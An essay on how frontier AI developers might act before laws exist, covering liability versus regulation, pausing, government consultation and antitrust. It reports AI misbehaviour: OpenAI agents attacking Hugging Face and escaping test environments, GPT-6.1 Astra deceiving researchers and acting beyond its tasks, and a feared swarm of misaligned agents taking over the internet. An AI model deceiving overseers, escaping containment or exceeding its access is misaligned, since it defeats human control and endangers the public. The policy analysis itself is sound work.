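Developers of the most capable models face questions with higher stakes than those raised by copied books or cloned voices, and they will often have to answer them before any legislature does. No single rule suits every case. The right choice depends a lot on whether the developer could undo a mistake or pay for the damage, because after the worst accidents it could do neither.

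### Four practices without a clear rule

- Internal use of unreleased models. Employees put a new model to work long before the public can use it. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to send the state summaries of their assessments, but no US statute sets tests that a model has to pass first. OpenAI has written its own rules. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, these include testing a model's alignment (whether it does what people intend) and monitoring it closely.
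- Disclosure of loss-of-control incidents. Developers mostly decide for themselves what to tell the public, since SB 53 apparently required no report even on the Hugging Face attack.
- Automated AI research. Developers use models to write the code and run the experiments that produce better models. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, blames this for AI advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026. No US law limits how much of the work people may hand over.
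- Handling of dangerous discoveries. A model may find a flaw in a cipher that banks rely on. American law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment somebody works them out, but a mathematician who breaks a cipher can generally publish the method.

### Rules a developer might follow

The simplest rule is to act until somebody forbids it. Thierer's permissionless innovation comes close to this for ordinary products, although he makes an exception for catastrophic harm. The Trump administration has leaned the same way on frontier AI. In September 2026 the president and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police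 yourselves." Developers who follow this rule learn things that nobody could learn by waiting, but they leave the courts to correct their errors afterwards. Karpf doubts that companies in an outright race for market share should police themselves at all (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*).

A developer could instead behave as if the strictest plausible rule will apply. Microsoft did something like this in 2018, when it extended the main rights in the EU's privacy law to customers worldwide. Catholic theologians argued for centuries about a similar question, what people should do when they doubt whether a law binds them. The probabilists, who followed the sixteenth-century Spanish friar Bartolomé de Medina, let a person act on a respectable opinion even if the opposite opinion was more likely to be right. Their opponents, the tutiorists, insisted on the safer course. The Church condemned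 the extreme form of tutiorism in 1690, understandably, since almost every action seems doubtful to somebody. But even the probabilists made an exception for danger to other people, so a hunter who can't tell whether the shape in the bushes is a deer or a man must not shoot.

For incidents, the strictest rule is fairly easy to find. A developer could report every escape within 72 hours, the deadline in New York's RAISE Act, even if nobody was hurt. Discoveries are harder because strict rules can conflict. A strict duty of openness would require a developer to publish the flaw in the cipher, while a strict duty of secrecy would forbid it.

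Collingridge's advice was to prefer decisions whose errors come to light quickly and are easy to correct. OpenAI has long defended a version of this called "iterative deployment", which means releasing models gradually so that the company and the public can learn from each one. This suits a model that customers use through the developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw it. Telling outsiders about each step also helps, because they may notice a mistake that the developer missed or did not want to see. The advice is less useful inside the company. OpenAI did not notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face until it was over, and a developer that hands its research to AI systems may not be able to tell which step to reverse.

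Some people also defend asking a government first. Sam Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that the United States should create an agency to license powerful models. Congress did not create one, but officials have been giving developers informal answers. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that in June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approved access customer by customer. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei likens this to "a secret regulatory regime" and broadly approves.

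Secrecy is a serious drawback, though. A developer that asks gets an answer that its competitors and the public cannot read, and Fuller listed keeping rules secret among his eight ways to fail at making law. But public rules come slowly. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

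A stricter rule is to pause until there is a law. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asked all developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Arámburo and Khanna (2026), in *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, report that a coalition of states made a narrower demand after the Hugging Face attack. The states told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it could show that it was able to do it "in a controlled and responsible way". Since legislation may never come, this is a better request than an open-ended pause because it sets a condition for starting again.

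Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now wants developers to slow down and use the time to study current models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), he still rejected a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human involvement.

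Finally, a developer could submit to private oversight in return for a safe harbour. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to inspect developers. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of inspection. A developer that joined would have to meet a heightened standard of care, but people harmed by its customers' misuse of its models could not sue it in tort, for example for negligence. Joining would be voluntary, and a developer that stayed out would keep its ordinary liability.

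Ball wants inspectors to look at whole companies rather than single models, so they would also examine models that only employees use. But the reward would do little for a developer whose own agents escaped, because no customer would have misused anything, and it would not block consumer-protection claims like the one California has brought against OpenAI. Competition between inspectors is also a risk. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the ratings were far too generous. Ball recognises the danger of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it.

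### When the developer cannot pay

Suppose a practice earns a developer $50 million and carries a 30% chance of a $400 million liability. The expected cost is $120 million, so a developer that could pay in full would drop the practice. But a developer with only $100 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected cost is $30 million and it would go ahead. Its victims would bear the other $90 million of the expected cost.

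| Developer's assets | Expected cost to the developer | Expected gain or loss | Goes ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $15 million | $35 million gain | Yes |
| $100 million | $30 million | $20 million gain | Yes |
| $200 million | $60 million | $10 million loss | No |
| $1 billion | $120 million | $70 million loss | No |

The threshold is about $167 million in assets, because 30% of that is $50 million. It falls to about $117 million if the $50 million stays in the company, where creditors can reach it too. Either way, the developers least able to compensate anyone have the most reason to take the risk. Lovo, the bankrupt voice-cloning company, is a small real example.

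The economist Steven Shavell explained the wider problem in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability makes a company pay after an accident, while regulation imposes requirements beforehand. Shavell compared them on four points:

- Knowledge. Companies usually know more than officials about the risks of what they do and the cost of reducing them. This favours liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to them.
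- Ability to pay. Liability works badly when the harm could exceed a company's assets, which favours regulation.
- The chance of escaping a lawsuit. Victims may not know who harmed them, or may be too scattered to sue. This also favours regulation. If victims in the example could prove their case only 40% of the time, even the $1 billion developer would expect to pay just $48 million, and it would go ahead.
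- Administrative cost. Courts deal only with accidents that happen, while regulators have to supervise everybody. This favours liability.

A developer's ability to pay matters more as the possible harm grows. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose a practice carried a 1% chance of $500 billion in damage, more than even the richest developer could pay. The expected damage would be $5 billion, but a developer able to pay $20 billion would bear only $200 million of it. If the practice earned $1 billion, it would look very profitable to the developer even though everyone else stood to lose an expected $4.8 billion.

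Officials know much less about frontier models than the people who build them, which still favours leaving decisions to developers. When such considerations conflicted, Shavell often recommended using both liability and regulation. He also argued that following the regulations should not excuse a company from liability, because companies would then do no more than the regulations required. This counts against Ball's proposal. Ball could answer that liability does little to prevent harms too large for anyone to pay for, so the public loses little by trading it for inspections. That is a good argument for catastrophes, but the safe harbour would also cover a fraud that costs people a few million dollars, where the argument is poor because the developer could easily repay them.

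Even before regulators act, a developer can count all the harm its conduct might cause, including harm it would never have to pay for.

### How far the data disputes are a guide

Developers that took training data first and defended the practice later have mostly done well. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion over its pirated books but kept its models, and Meta won its case. These outcomes may not justify treating frontier risks the same way.

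That approach depends on harm that courts can put a price on, victims who can sue, and a developer who can pay. Authors whose books Anthropic pirated could claim a share of the settlement, and they still have their books and careers. If an agent shut down a hospital's systems and patients died, no payment could compensate them.

Still, some data disputes involved harm that money can't easily repair, such as strangers being able to identify someone from a photograph. And some frontier accidents are fairly ordinary. Hugging Face, for example, can add up what it spent investigating the attack. A developer whose agent briefly leaves a test environment and harms nobody is closer to a company in a scraping dispute than to one that has caused a disaster.

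The lesson from the data disputes applies to only some frontier decisions. A developer that keeps an incident quiet can publish it later, though the delay costs other developers time to fix the same weakness. But a developer cannot take back a dangerous method after publishing it. Internal use and automated research are harder to classify, because nothing goes wrong on most days but a single failure might be irreversible. In these cases, a developer should ask how bad the worst plausible failure could be and whether anybody would notice in time to stop it.

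### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced such a decision in September 2026 over GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Researchers expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the model tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*).

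OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The same persistence that makes an agent useful can also lead it to bypass access restrictions.

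No statute required OpenAI to hold the model back, and the company deserves credit for doing so. But the sacrifice was modest, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It was also under heavy pressure. Alabama was investigating it over Hugging Face. Two days before the announcement, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment again and that the company was pausing training for a second time. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. If OpenAI had released a model it knew to be deceptive and something had gone wrong, its own test results would have been strong evidence against it in court.

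The decision is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, and weaker evidence that the company would accept a large loss. It also protected only the public, since withholding a model does not stop employees from using it. OpenAI's worst known accidents happened during internal testing.

### The request to pause cryptography research

While testing unreleased models in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects internet traffic. The two companies said in a joint statement on December 5 that they had promptly told the US government and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026). VandeHei adds that Google, to a lesser extent, had reported similar progress. None of the companies had broken the encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

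Officials were alarmed. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to halt this research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and cites a fear that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether every company complied. The NSA has since pushed back on the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

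The two companies restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and added safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used ciphers. They also consulted the government on what to disclose and when, but they did not announce a pause. Both are moving their own systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

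Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described new attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. The difference makes sense. People who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker privately and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. A flaw in the mathematics of a widely used cipher has no single maker to fix it, and replacing the cipher everywhere takes years. Announcing that the flaw exists gives people a reason to start replacing the cipher, and withholding the method means attackers have to find it themselves.

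The companies' main argument against stopping altogether, taken from the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, is that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. They also say early testing gives defenders time to act. The NSA's best reply would be that adversaries could steal a discovery from an American company. Both arguments support strong security and a small group of researchers, which the companies seem largely to have accepted.

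This was a sensible way to ask a government first, because the companies took advice without treating the government's preference as final. The NSA protects American codes but also breaks foreign ones, so it may sometimes want to keep a weakness quiet for reasons the public would not share. Limited cooperation has a precedent. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials recommended that American cryptographers voluntarily show the NSA their papers before publication, and a number of them did, though they could still publish over the agency's objections.

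### Agreeing to pause together

A developer that slows down alone breaks no competition law, but developers that agree to slow down together might. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering the reasons for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

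Safety is hard to weigh in that comparison. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The justices answered that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition was harmful. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the case arguably stops judges from weighing competition against safety at all.

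The question reached court within a week of Amodei's first essay, in which he called on September 12, 2026 for developers in democratic countries to coordinate. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly welcomed the proposal the same day. On September 18, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies that make them in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies had agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which would give subscribers less for their money. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

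The plaintiffs' theory is plausible, but they have few facts to support it. Four executives who praise an idea in public have not necessarily agreed to do anything, and it's hard to tell how much better ChatGPT would have been without the alleged agreement. But the theory would fit a real joint pause quite well. A developer quoted on the legal website Lawfare expects to slow down or pause temporarily if others near the frontier do so "in a verifiable manner". If several companies made and kept that promise, a plaintiff could call it an agreement.

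Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). By October AI companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed this as an attempt to shut out competitors, as the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* puts it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable because an agreement among the leaders to slow down could preserve their lead if newcomers also had to obey it, and industries have used safety as a pretext for limiting competition before.

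Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. The Justice Department already issues business review letters, which tell companies whether it would challenge a plan. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust enforcement may deter joint safety testing and information sharing, which seem much easier to defend than a joint pause. A Lawfare article from March 2026 suggests that the agencies could say they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

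Developers can do a lot without an antitrust exemption. Each can slow down alone, and they can lobby together for a law that slows everyone, because the Supreme Court has held since the 1960s that antitrust law does not punish joint petitions to government. Ball suggests that a government or private body could pass safety information between competitors. A developer could also request a business review letter on a specific plan rather than guess how antitrust enforcers would respond to it.

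### If a careful developer slows down

The most common objection to restraint is that it lets less careful rivals take the lead. Anthropic gave this reason when it dropped its promise to pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both slowed down. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

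Invented numbers help show when the objection works. Suppose two careless developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, for a combined risk of almost 4%. If one stops, the risk falls to 2%, and the other would have to become nearly twice as dangerous to cancel the benefit, perhaps by rushing to take the first one's customers. If one of the two is careful and has only a 0.5% chance, the total falls from about 2.5% to 2% when it stops, and its rival would have to become only a quarter more dangerous to cancel the benefit. So a careful developer has a better reason to stay in the race than a careless one, but nearly every developer believes it is the careful one.

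Amodei adds that a careful developer makes its rivals behave better, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, Anthropic's withdrawal would make other developers more dangerous. But his evidence is his own experience, and he runs a leading developer that benefits from the argument. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

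The objection also covers less than developers imply. It is strongest against a long pause in training and hardly applies to reporting incidents, guarding dangerous findings or watching agents during tests, which take money and attention but rarely give a rival the lead. OpenAI's stricter monitoring uses computing power it could use elsewhere, but that is far from giving up the race. Its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra apparently caused a delay of weeks. Foreign rivals are a harder case, since neither American law nor an agreement among American companies would bind them. They are a good reason to keep some lead, though not necessarily to extend it as fast as possible.

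A developer can also make its restraint easier for others to match by letting outsiders verify it. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, whether or not rivals did the same, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. By November Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators. If several developers let outsiders in, each could see whether the others were slowing down without relying on their word.
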